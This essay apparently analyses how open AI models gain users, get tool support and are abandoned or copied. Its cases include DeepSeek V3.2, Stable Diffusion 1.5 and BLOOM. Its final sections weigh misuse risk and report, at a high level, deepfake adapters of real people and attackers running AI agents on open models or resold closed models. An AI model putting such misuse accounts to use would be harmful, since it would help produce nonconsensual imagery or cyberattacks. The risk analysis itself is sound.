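The files in a release don't include a working program, so somebody has to write code that performs the model's calculations. Most people get this code from Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model definitions. When someone loads a model, Transformers reads the name of its architecture (the design of its layers) in the configuration file and looks it up in a list. If the name is there, the library builds the network and fills it with the downloaded weights. A fine-tune of Llama works immediately because it has the same architecture as Llama.

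If a model's architecture is new, someone has to add it to the Transformers library. The developer can instead put its own code in the model's repository, but users then have to run a stranger's code, which a careful company may not allow. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), the library grew from 40 architectures to more than 400 in five years, with one to three new models added every week. People install it more than 3 million times a day, though automated tests surely account for many of those installations.

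Adding a model to Hugging Face's *Transformers* library makes it available in many other programs. According to the library's documentation, the main fine-tuning tools, such as Axolotl and Unsloth, rely on its model definitions. vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving a model to many users at once, can use them too. But the general-purpose code may be slow, so the serving programs' engineers often write a faster version for each important architecture.

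DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, an experimental model that DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025, shows how much work this can take. Before writing each token, an ordinary language model uses a mechanism called attention to compare its current position with every earlier token and draw most on the relevant ones. With a 100,000-token document, that means 100,000 comparisons in each layer for every new token. V3.2-Exp adds a small network, the indexer, which quickly scores the earlier tokens and keeps the best 2,048. Full attention then looks only at those, about one-fiftieth of the document.

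To support this, the vLLM engineers had to store an extra set of numbers for every token, in a different layout from the one ordinary attention uses. A server processes several users' texts in one calculation to save time, so the engineers had to mark where each text began and ended, or the indexer could have picked tokens from another user's document. They also connected vLLM to DeepSeek's own fast routines for the chips.

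People from vLLM, Red Hat, Meta and NVIDIA worked on vLLM support for DeepSeek-V3.2 and published it on launch day. But one way of dividing the model between chips had a bug, and the team was still checking vLLM's results against DeepSeek's official accuracy figures. LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) announced support in SGLang the same day.

People with ordinary computers had to wait much longer. Many of them use llama.cpp, a program that reads GGUF files and on which desktop apps such as LM Studio and Ollama were built. The program had no working version of V3.2's attention until 29 March 2026, six months after the experimental release, when the contributor fairydreaming (2026) submitted proof-of-concept code. That code ran only on ordinary processors and NVIDIA chips and didn't yet process long texts any faster.

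Small mistakes can also make a release unusable. GLM-5.2 has an indexer in only some of its layers, but llama.cpp's loading code required one in every layer, so every GGUF copy of the model failed to load. According to llama.cpp's *model : glm-dsa load DSA indexer tensors as optional*, the program didn't use the indexer's weights at the time. The fix let it load layers without them.

Some developers arrange support before they release a model. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists Hugging Face, vLLM, llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio and several large cloud companies among its launch partners. OpenAI had trained the models on a new prompt format, which marks who is speaking and when the model calls a tool. It therefore published code that converts conversations into that format, along with example programs for running the models. On the day of the release, vLLM (2025) announced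 that its server could run GPT-OSS, including the models' built-in web browsing and Python tools.

### Does tool support bring users?

People can't use a model their software won't load, but the cases above give only mixed evidence that good support at launch brings many users. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp both had vLLM support on their first day, and the final V3.2 kept the same architecture as V3.2-Exp, yet GPT-OSS became a great success and V3.2 lagged. GPT-OSS also worked in llama.cpp, while V3.2 didn't. This can't explain much of the gap, though, because the compressed V3.2 files that fairydreaming made needed over 400 GB of memory, more than almost any home computer has. Copies by intermediaries also sit in other repositories, so their downloads wouldn't have raised DeepSeek's count.

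Qwen3.5 is harder to reconcile with the idea that launch support matters a great deal. Interconnects reported that open-source tools for research on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) took about a month and a half after release to work well with it. Yet the 35-billion-parameter version had a RAM score of 10.44 after a week and 8.75 after 60 days. Many people presumably only wanted to run the model, which needs fewer tools than research does. Qwen's large following may also have been willing to wait, while a less familiar developer might have lost those users.

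GPT-OSS also had what Interconnects calls a bumpy launch, despite OpenAI's preparations. Daily downloads of the 120B version fell from about 61,000 in the first week to 51,000 in the second, then rose to around 120,000 over the rest of the month. This pattern could mean that tools improved and people came back, or that companies finished their first trials and moved to regular use.

Popularity also brings tool support. In *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 on a single DGX Spark with llama.cpp*, Morishige recalls that llama.cpp couldn't run DeepSeek V4 Flash in May 2026. The only option then was DwarfStar 4, a program written specifically for that model. When DeepSeek released an updated version on 31 July, Unsloth published GGUF files the same day. Programmers did this work because they expected people to want the model. A release nobody is waiting for may never get the same help, so simply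 comparing well-supported and badly supported models would overstate how many users tool support attracts.

Delays in support offer a better test. Researchers could record the day each model began to work in llama.cpp and compare downloads of its GGUF copies with those of similar models in the weeks before and after. Breakages like the one that affected GLM-5.2 would be especially useful because they have little to do with how good the model is.

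### How researchers left TensorFlow for PyTorch

Programmers also had to choose between frameworks, the libraries in which they write model code. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and it was well established when Facebook released PyTorch about a year later, but most researchers had moved to PyTorch by 2019.

The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019) counted papers at five leading conferences that mentioned PyTorch or TensorFlow but not both, excluding papers by Google and Facebook staff. PyTorch papers rose from 167 in 2018 to 588 in 2019, or from 38% to 67% of the total, while TensorFlow papers barely changed, from 278 to 285. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, 166 papers used PyTorch and 74 used TensorFlow, according to KDnuggets' *OpenAI is Adopting PyTorch… They Aren’t Alone* (2020).

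PyTorch and TensorFlow are closer together in broader counts. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* searched the full text of research papers and found about 1,800 that mentioned each framework in the first half of 2019, although PyTorch mentions had grown 194% in a year. A full-text search also counts papers that only mention a framework in passing.

In his Gradient article, Horace He argued that researchers moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch because PyTorch was simpler, easier to debug and roughly as fast, while TensorFlow kept confusing users by changing how they were supposed to write code. Once PyTorch had a majority, he thought, researchers had further reasons to choose it, because more published code was available in it, their collaborators probably preferred it, and writing in it would help others use their work. He therefore expected any return to TensorFlow to be slow, even if Google fixed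 TensorFlow's problems.

Companies were slower than researchers to switch from TensorFlow to PyTorch. In early 2020, TensorFlow still appeared in about twice as many job listings as PyTorch, down from three times as many ten months earlier. Companies already had working TensorFlow systems, and TensorFlow was better at running models on phones and on servers without Python. Researchers often start new projects, so trying another framework is easier for them.

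The move eventually made it harder for models written in TensorFlow to spread. In version 5 of Transformers, released in December 2025, Hugging Face dropped support for TensorFlow and Flax, both backed by Google, and kept only PyTorch. A team that writes a new model in TensorFlow now has to convert it before most of the Hub's tools can use it.

This history suggests that habit can delay a change without preventing it. TensorFlow had an early lead, a rich sponsor and most of the tutorials, but it still lost its majority among researchers in about a year to PyTorch, which people found easier to use. Habit then protected PyTorch in the same way.

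### Why popular models become more popular

Habit can keep people using the same models. Interconnects notes that researchers have designed countless methods and datasets to work with Qwen. A student who copies a training script from a Qwen tutorial will probably fine-tune a Qwen model, then publish another script that uses Qwen. Software authors also choose a default model for their examples, and many users never change it. Lists on the Hub can reinforce these habits by showing popular models first. The Transformers documentation links to a list of more than a million compatible models sorted by trending, and people can also sort the Hub's models by downloads.

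In a simple mathematical model, early luck alone can give one of two equally good AI models most of the users. Each AI model starts with one user, and each newcomer picks one with a probability equal to its current share of users. If the first newcomer picks model A, A has two of the three users, so the next newcomer picks it with probability 2/3. The shares eventually settle, but they are equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, so in one run out of five, one model ends up with more than 90% of the users. Real users also care about quality, which makes such extreme results less likely when one model is clearly better.

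We can observe only one history of the model market, so we can't tell how much of Qwen's success came from luck. For songs, Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several histories at once in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, later known as Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the others into eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's download counts started at zero.

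Downloads by the group that chose independently measured quality, meaning how much people liked a song without knowing what others thought. All eight worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, so any difference between them had to come from chance and visitors' influence on each other.

In all eight worlds, popular songs had a larger share of downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller one, than in the independent group. A song's success was also harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds, which was larger than the difference between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

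In the first version of the experiment, visitors saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, the website ranked them by downloads in a single column, much like a sorted list on the Hub, and the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable.

A 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed its 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the true order of popularity. The false ranking came true for most songs, though the very best recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall. If this carries over to models, a burst of artificial downloads could help a mediocre model for a while but probably wouldn't hold back an excellent one permanently.

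The social influence that Salganik and colleagues found in their song experiment may carry over only partly to AI models. Little is at stake in choosing a song, and the choice depends on taste, while a developer can test a model on sample tasks and has a reason to do so before building a product on it. When Shen and Sood bought stars and inflated download counts for Python packages, they found no detectable increase in later use. However, Salganik and colleagues thought social influence would be far stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because of marketing and media attention.

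A popular model is also easier to use because it has more tutorials, working adapters, tested compressed copies and answers to common errors. A newcomer who follows the crowd may therefore be making a sensible choice even if another model scores slightly higher. Music Lab did not include this effect, since a song sounds the same however many people download it. For models, it may matter more than the social influence that Music Lab measured.

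Despite these advantages, no developer has stayed ahead for long. People moved from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen within three years. New projects and releases keep giving people a reason to choose again, whereas Music Lab's 48 songs never changed. Mentions in research papers seem to shift more slowly. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers and found Llama in 1.92% of those from July and August 2026, compared with 1.30% for Qwen. Yet by February, Qwen had already been the base for six times as many new derivatives as Llama. Keenable's counts cover mentions, not use, and researchers may name Llama only to compare a newer model with it.

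### What developers find difficult

Surveying developers is another way to compare quality with the other explanations. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* (2026) reports that 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla also published the problems with open models named by 1,411 of the developers, who could each name several. The regional range covers the six regions with at least 140 respondents.

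| Problem | All developers | Range across regions |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% | 25–29% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% | 18–39% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% | 18–31% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% | 11–30% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% | 16–31% |
| Evaluating or comparing models | 18% | 14–26% |
| Fine-tuning or customising | 18% | 11–22% |
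| Integrating with existing systems | 18% | 7–26% |
| Documentation or learning resources | 17% | 15–20% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% | 13–22% |

With this many respondents, each overall figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Weak performance is therefore clearly a less common complaint than cost, but the order of the top few problems is uncertain. Complaints about cost vary least across regions, while complaints about deployment vary far more, from 11% in East Asia outside Greater China to 30% in South America.

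Mozilla concludes that tooling rather than capability explains why fewer open models reach production. Apart from the list of problems, its main evidence is that the share of professional developers with closed models in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share with open models rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that large companies would have overcome the problem if it were only a lack of money or expertise.

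But large companies may also have stricter security rules than small ones, existing contracts with closed providers, or more reason to avoid Chinese models. Any of these would keep the figure for open models flat even if the tools were excellent.

Mozilla has an interest in the conclusion that open models are good enough and lack only investment. The company, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open-source software, and its announcement of the report urges readers to be "owners, not renters" of AI and calls for investment in open tools. SlashData, which ran the survey, reaches much the same conclusion, but it worked as Mozilla's partner.

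The survey probably also understates the importance of quality. Developers generally choose a model that can do the job, so a question about problems with the models they use can't show how many they rejected for performing badly. The answers are better evidence about what happens after developers choose a model. Mozilla found that developers who had given up on open models named operational problems more often than those who stayed, while the two groups complained about cost and compliance at similar rates.

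## Why are open projects abandoned, and what happens to their users?

In Mozilla's survey, developers named maintenance and updates as a problem with open models nearly as often as cost. Part of the worry is presumably that the people behind a release will stop working on it. Many do stop, but this affects users of a program much more than users of a model.

### When is a project abandoned?

People usually consider a software project abandoned when nobody changes the code or answers users who report problems. Researchers look for commits, which are changes saved in Git, and decide how long a project must go without one before they call it inactive.

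Estimates of how many developers leave a project depend heavily on how long someone must be inactive before being counted as gone. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, tested several cut-offs on the main developers of popular GitHub projects. They looked only at gaps between two commits by the same person, so the developer had returned after every gap. A six-month cut-off would have wrongly counted 41% of these developers as gone at least once, a one-year cut-off 18% and a two-year cut-off 5%. They chose one year.

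Developers can also keep working on a project that has no recent commits. Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, wrote to the developers of popular projects that had had no commits for a year. Of the 118 who replied, 17 said they were still maintaining the project. One was writing a new version and didn't want to publish it yet.

*MALTA* (2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes-or-no label. The score measures a project's commits and its handling of outside contributions over 18 months, with the preceding 24 months as a baseline, so a project that was always slow doesn't automatically look abandoned. *Individual context-free online community health indicators* (2023) similarly concludes that single activity measures, read without context, fail to identify which projects will last.

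A model is abandoned when its publisher stops updating the files, answering questions and releasing successors. But its weights don't change, so the same input gives the same output years later, which is why search services can still rely on all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Some software also keeps working without updates. In Coelho and Valente's survey, 17 developers considered their projects finished, and one explained that the program used only Git and basic Unix tools, which hardly change.

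A model needs other software to run, and that software changes. *Bolo* (2026) ran Hub models with above-average downloads (more than 48,754, the average among models with any downloads) using the standard code from Hugging Face's documentation. Many failed, often because a package was missing. Some may never have worked with that code, so neglect isn't the only possible cause. A person can usually fix a missing package in a few minutes, but nobody is going to do this by hand for hundreds of thousands of models.

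A model can also become less useful as the world changes. A spam filter from 2022 will miss newer spamming tactics, and a language model contains no information about events after its training.

### How much upkeep models get

In *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) collected the commit histories of more than 380,000 models in November 2023. The median model had three commits and one author, and 71% had fewer than five commits. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, while the mean was 52.6 days. A typical publisher seems to upload a model, fix a few things within the hour and then stop updating it.

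They then used a clustering method to sort the models by features such as the number of commits, the gaps between them and the share of user discussions that were closed. It put 62,818 models (16.4%) in a high-maintenance group and 319,477 in a low-maintenance group. They set the number of groups to two, so the 16.4% depends partly on that choice. It may also be too high, because some training programs save a new commit after every step. One repository had 97,237 commits.

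Most of the commits were small improvements, such as a README edit or a replacement file. A neural network that classified the commits by their messages labeled 89.3% as small improvements and about 2.5% as error fixes. The exact shares are uncertain, because the researchers agreed with the network on 86% of the 125 messages they checked by hand.

Models in the high-maintenance group had an average of 11,390 downloads, compared with 241 in the low-maintenance group. People may prefer maintained models, but publishers also have more reason to maintain a model when people use it and ask questions. The average share of closed discussions in the low-maintenance group was 0.1%, probably because most of these models had no discussions.

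### Why software projects stop

Coelho and Valente provide the best evidence on why popular software projects stop. Among the 5,000 GitHub projects with the most stars in September 2016, they found 618 that looked inactive or whose owners had declared them unmaintained. They gathered the reasons from developers' replies and README files. After leaving out finished projects and those whose developers planned to return, they had 104 failures, some with more than one cause.

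| Reason | Projects | Example from the developers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger competitor appeared | 27 | Google released a library with the same purpose |
| Nobody needed the project any more | 20 | It supported old operating systems that the developer had dropped |
| Lack of time | 18 | The developer went back to work after a long vacation |
| Lack of interest | 18 | The developer moved on to other projects |
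| Outdated technology | 14 | Apple dropped a feature that the project relied on |
| Code too hard to maintain | 7 | Early design decisions had made changes too difficult |
| Conflicts among developers | 3 | The owners of a larger project ended support for plugins |
| Legal problems or acquisition | 3 | A company bought the project and made a private version |

Money was also scarce, as 69% of the developers who replied had received no funding.

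Lack of time and lack of interest together account for more failures of open projects than competition does. They probably matter less for models, because a finished model still works after its publisher loses interest. Competition probably matters more, because a better model of the same size can replace an old one fairly quickly, at least in new projects.

Only 16% of the failed projects had guidelines for outside contributors, compared with 72% of the 104 most popular projects, and 27% had automatic testing, compared with 68%. Coelho and Valente suggest these practices affect whether a project survives. But the 104 least popular projects in the sample lacked them about as often as the failed ones, so the difference may mostly reflect popularity.

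### How many survive losing their main developers

Avelino and colleagues estimated each project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. They identified each file's main authors from who created it and who changed it most, then found the smallest group of developers who together had mainly written at least half the files. Of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 57% had a truck factor of 1 and another 25% had 2.

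In 315 projects (16%), all the main developers had left at some point, most often in the first two years of development. Of these projects, 128 (41%) recovered because one or more other people took over a large part of the work. For example, the two main developers of composer/satis stopped in 2015, and by January 2017 another person had done enough to count as a main developer. A single person took over in 86% of the recoveries, and nearly two-thirds of the recoveries came within a year of the main developers leaving.

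The other 187 projects, about 10% of the sample, didn't recover. The true share of popular projects that lose their developers for good may be higher, because the researchers had excluded projects whose owners labelled them unmaintained. But some projects that had recently lost their developers may have recovered after the study.

Avelino and colleagues also heard from 33 of the people who had taken over abandoned projects. About half said they did it because they were using the software themselves. Lack of time was the most common difficulty, and about a fifth of those who answered the question had trouble getting permission to change the main repository, sometimes because the owner had disappeared.

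*Myth* (2024) disputes that losing core developers is critical. It summarises an earlier study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% left for at least a year. Those who left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Departures are therefore less final than the truck factor implies, but they still leave many projects without their main developer for a year or more.

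### AI tools

Recent studies of AI software suggest that small research tools often stop being updated. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) examined tools for testing how well models handle corrupted or deliberately misleading inputs. Of 27 tools that their owners had not formally closed, 22 had gone at least 180 days without a commit by 21 January 2026. Some of the 22 may only be paused, since the six-month cut-off in Avelino and colleagues' test was wrong about 41% of developers at least once.

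*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) covers tools that check models for bias against groups of people. Inactive projects had often gone two to four years without a commit. Many active projects were only one to three years old, so they may be active mainly because they are new.

The usual explanation for abandonment is that researchers write a tool for a paper and then move on. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) partly supports this. Among its 18,247 scientific repositories, computer science projects had the shortest average lifespan, and projects with academic involvement tended to have shorter lives than others. Projects that relied on more outside software also ended sooner. Overall, though, the paper reports that scientific software lasts longer than people might expect.

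People who depend on a failed project are left with its faults. In Coelho and Valente's sample, the median failed project had 18 unresolved issues and five proposed code changes waiting for an answer. Most of the failed projects had few other projects depending on them, but one Ruby project had 2,460.

### Forks as rescue, rivalry or copy

Users can fork an abandoned project and carry on the work themselves, but these forks rarely become popular. The median failed project in Coelho and Valente's study had 400 forks, but three-quarters of the projects had no fork with more than 13 stars. Most people probably fork a project only to propose a change to the original or to keep a backup.

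Two forks did become major projects. One was a substantial rewrite of an audio player whose developer had lost interest, and it gained 70 contributors. The other was Google's fork of a component for Android apps, which Google then developed mainly for its own use. A fork can also compete with an original that is still active, and its role can change.

In August 2022, a programmer using the name AUTOMATIC1111 published what became the most popular early interface for Stable Diffusion, a program that let people make images in a web browser without writing code. Updates stopped for several weeks in spring 2023, and many users moved to a fork by Vladimir Mandic that was still getting fixes. Mandic's fork, now called SD.Next, continued as a competitor after AUTOMATIC1111 resumed work.

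In February 2024, the developer lllyasviel published another fork, Forge, which managed memory better and so ran large models on cheaper graphics cards. A few months later, lllyasviel announced that Forge would become experimental and advised ordinary users to return to the original. Other programmers then forked Forge to maintain a stable version. Updates to AUTOMATIC1111's program largely stopped after July 2024.

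These forks probably did better than most because users could keep many of the extensions and settings they had collected for the original interface. Other users switched to ComfyUI, a separate program with a very different design. In the year to August 2025, the account that repackages models for ComfyUI had 5.4% of downloads of new models, according to Longpre and colleagues.

Forking a model's repository is easier than forking a program's, because the new owner doesn't have to understand or repair anything. A copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original. Improving the model is harder, since that takes further training.

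### A well-kept model that few built on

BigScience, an international project with more than a thousand researchers, released the language model BLOOM in July 2022. The model has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 languages, and its developers described its training data in unusual detail. Castaño and colleagues counted 22 contributors and 108 commits in its repository, the second-most commits among the 100 most popular models.

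Yet BLOOM never became a common base for other models, though the evidence for this is indirect. Castaño and colleagues analysed the words in 87,775 model cards and identified one topic as text generation. Its ten main words included "llama", the name of Meta's model, and "7b" and "13b", two of that model's sizes. BLOOM was not among them, although it came out seven months before Llama.

BLOOM's size is the most likely reason people built on Meta's LLaMA instead. BLOOM takes 352 GB at 16 bits per weight and 88 GB even at 4 bits, far more than a home graphics card holds. The first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, had 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained them on roughly three times as much text as BLOOM. People could run the smaller ones at home and get good results. They built on LLaMA even though its licence allowed only research, while BLOOM's allowed commercial use with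 a list of banned purposes.

BigScience also published smaller versions of BLOOM, starting at 560 million parameters. These were much easier to adapt, and Hugging Face used one of them in its tutorials on adapters. But BigScience was a temporary project and never released a successor to BLOOM, so users who wanted a better model had to find one from another developer.

### A withdrawn model that lived on

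Stable Diffusion 1.5 was maintained less than BLOOM but used far more. Runway released the image generator in October 2022. Stability AI paid for the computing but later said it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. In 2024, the model's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page on Hugging Face showed 16 commits, and most of the visible ones were almost two years old. The page also had 11,200 likes and 214 discussions.

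On 29 August 2024, Runway removed the model from the Hub. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". Stanford researchers had found in December 2023 that LAION-5B, the collection of image links used to train the model, included links to images of child sexual abuse, and people were using the model to make more such images.

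*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024) was written by AI safety researchers who had recently asked Runway and Hugging Face why the model was still available. They think their questions led to its removal, but Runway didn't confirm this. Hugging Face told them that it hadn't taken the model down itself.

Lack of maintenance seems a weak reason for removing the model. It was the Hub's most popular image generator, and people had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the previous month, so it was still useful without upkeep.

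Copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 appeared almost as soon as it was removed. One, listed on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, came from an account with a single member, who last updated it nine days after the removal. At one point this copy had 2.36 million downloads a month. The makers of ComfyUI uploaded another, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page describes as an archive of a 2022 model several generations behind. The model's licence allows anyone to redistribute it, provided they pass on the licence's list of banned uses.

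Longpre and colleagues ranked models created on the Hub between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. The single-member account's copy was second, with 2.4% of downloads, and the archive was fifth, with 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which ranked first with 2.8%. The one-year window was meant to filter out old models, but the ranking included copies of this two-year-old model because their repositories were new.

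Many people needed this exact model because the thousands of art-style adapters that hobbyists had made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally don't work with a newer generator of a different design. An exact copy makes them all usable again. The archive's makers compared the copy's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with the original's, so users could be confident that nobody had altered the weights.

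### What users lose and what they keep

When Runway removed the model, people who already had the files could keep using them, but programs that fetched the model by name got an error. On Hugging Face's forum, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought the missing page was a licence problem and asked for access. Another user explained that the repository was gone and suggested the copy. Many programs needed only one line changed to work again.

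The new page has neither the old discussions nor anyone responsible for the model. The copy's description, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, states that the copy's owner has no connection with Runway and marks several of the old instructions as deprecated. Users have to trust a stranger's account or check the files themselves.

A publisher can stop supporting a model in a day but usually can't make it unavailable. Platforms can't always do that either. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies, because people were using them to make nonconsensual pornography. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on the chat service Discord, saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

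Removal can still make a model harder to find. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, argued in PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, leaving them only in the darkest corners of the internet. Runway's decision didn't test this, because Hugging Face kept hosting the copies.

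Few models disappear from the Hugging Face Hub. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 of the repositories it was studying, or 0.2%, had become inaccessible, perhaps because their owners had deleted or renamed them. It therefore calls releases on the Hub relatively brittle. That description seems too strong for such a small share, though the losses would add up over several years.

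A deleted model stays available only if someone else has kept a copy and is willing to share it. That was never in doubt for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had millions of downloads. It is much less certain for models with fewer than 200 downloads, which make up more than half of those on the Hub, because the only remaining copy may belong to someone who has forgotten about it.

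## Does low uptake make a release less risky?

Most models on the Hub have very few users, which probably limits some kinds of harm they can do. Writing scam messages or faking pictures of a classmate takes little skill, so this kind of misuse should grow with the number of people who use a model. By this "many-users argument", a release that few people can find or run would add little misuse of this kind.

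One capable group is enough to cause rarer and much worse harms, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital network or the spread of an engineered disease. That group will look for the model that suits its purpose, however few likes the model has, and it can take its time because nobody can recall the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer also normally can't see what people do with their copies.

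### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use a model and 1 in 10,000 of them misuses it in some everyday way. That gives 100 cases. If only 100,000 people used the model, the same rate would give 10 cases, so everyday misuse falls in proportion to uptake.

Now suppose that 100 dangerous groups would also like to use the model, and each has a 5% chance of obtaining it and being able to run it. If one group's success doesn't affect another's, the chance that at least one succeeds is

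P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is each group's chance and n is the number of groups. With p = 0.05 and n = 100, P is 99.4%. If the tenfold fall in uptake also cuts each group's chance to 0.5%, P falls only to 39.4%. Everyday misuse has dropped by 90%, but there is still about a two-in-five chance that a dangerous group can run the model.

The average number of groups that succeed falls tenfold, from 5 to 0.5. If each group did separate damage, low uptake would therefore reduce the harm as much as it does with everyday misuse. P is the better measure when one success is about as bad as five, which might be true of a disease that spreads by itself.

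The gap between the two arguments also depends on the number of dangerous groups. With ten groups instead of 100, the same fall in uptake cuts P about eightfold, from 40.1% to 4.9%, so the two arguments give nearly the same result. With 100 groups, uptake would have to fall a hundredfold to bring P down to 4.9%.

The weakest assumption is that a group's chance falls as fast as uptake. If a model is unpopular only because nobody has heard of it, a group that searches carefully may still have its 5% chance, which would leave P at 99.4%. The groups' chances may also not be independent. If all the groups lack the necessary chips, they will all fail, and P will be much lower than the formula gives. The reason for a model's low uptake therefore matters more to the risk than its download count.

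### Fake images of real people

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people, provide good evidence for the many-users argument. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the image site Civitai at the end of 2024. Uploaders almost always used this tag for models that imitate a particular person. The models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and about 80% of them were LoRA adapters. According to guides and model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues found, people could train a LoRA adapter in as little as 15 minutes, with about 20 photographs and a 24 GB graphics card.

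Downloads of these models are much less concentrated than on the Hub, where 1.5% of repositories account for nearly all downloads. The 100 most popular celebrity models had less than 10% of the downloads, and the others averaged about 390 each. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. An adapter that imitates one person can badly hurt that person even if only a few people download it.

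There are so many adapters largely because their base models are popular and fit on home computers. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the Flux family, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Flux probably didn't cause all of this growth, since image generation was becoming more popular anyway. But in a sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 44.3% of the Flux adapters from December imitated real people. If Flux had needed a rack of data-centre chips, few hobbyists could have made these adapters.

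Misuse didn't rise in proportion to use, though. In the hand-labelled sample, deepfake models accounted for 8.5% of downloads of Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai and 21% of downloads of Flux variants. On Hugging Face the shares were 0.05% and 3.3%. Flux makes more realistic pictures and is easier to adapt, which may explain its higher shares. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it shows, while Civitai had no explicit ban on models that imitate people without their consent. So the same number of users can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what the model is good at and where people share it.

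A fairly small group made most of these models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975. About half the accounts uploaded only one model each, so the other half uploaded 96% of the total. This complicates the many-users argument, because a few skilled people can supply a very large number of unskilled ones. Kapoor and colleagues note that once somebody has published a model tuned to a specific person, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop.

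Hawkins and colleagues didn't run any of the models, so they can't tell how many of the resulting images were sexual. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for. Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models in the hand-labelled sample, 96% imitated women. The study also missed private models, and each download can produce any number of images. Removing the public models later had limited effect because users saved thousands of them and uploaded them elsewhere.

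### Attackers with cheap open models

Evidence about hackers' use of AI has recently become much stronger. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers are using programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These programs were originally written for security testers. Attackers run them on cheap open models, or on closed models they buy access to from illegal resellers.

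This fits the many-users argument fairly well, because the attacks spread when the tools became cheap and easy to get. Even some well-resourced attackers seem to choose convenient tools. Martin reports that the FBI has warned of both criminals and state-sponsored groups using Artex, currently the most prominent of these programs.

But the NCSC's account doesn't suggest that an unpopular model would be safe. Attack programs of this kind usually let the user choose the model, so attackers can use any capable open model. Martin's article doesn't name the models, so it can't show whether attackers prefer popular ones.

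The attacks so far also differ from those the one-group argument is mainly about. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The tools did make the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, and defenders can easily detect the programs because they are noisy, though future versions may be quieter.

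In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected most groups outside the top tier to adapt commercial and open models instead of building their own. If so, releases matter most to the many mid-level groups, and the most advanced attackers depend on them less.

There is less direct evidence for the one-group argument, partly because the worst harms are rare. One relevant case is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers used an AI agent to link the stages of their operation. Anthropic gave the campaign the highest possible risk score, although the attackers used about as many techniques as groups with a medium score. Anthropic expects the code that attackers build around a model to increasingly distinguish dangerous attackers from others. A skilled group can evidently get far more out of a model than most users do.

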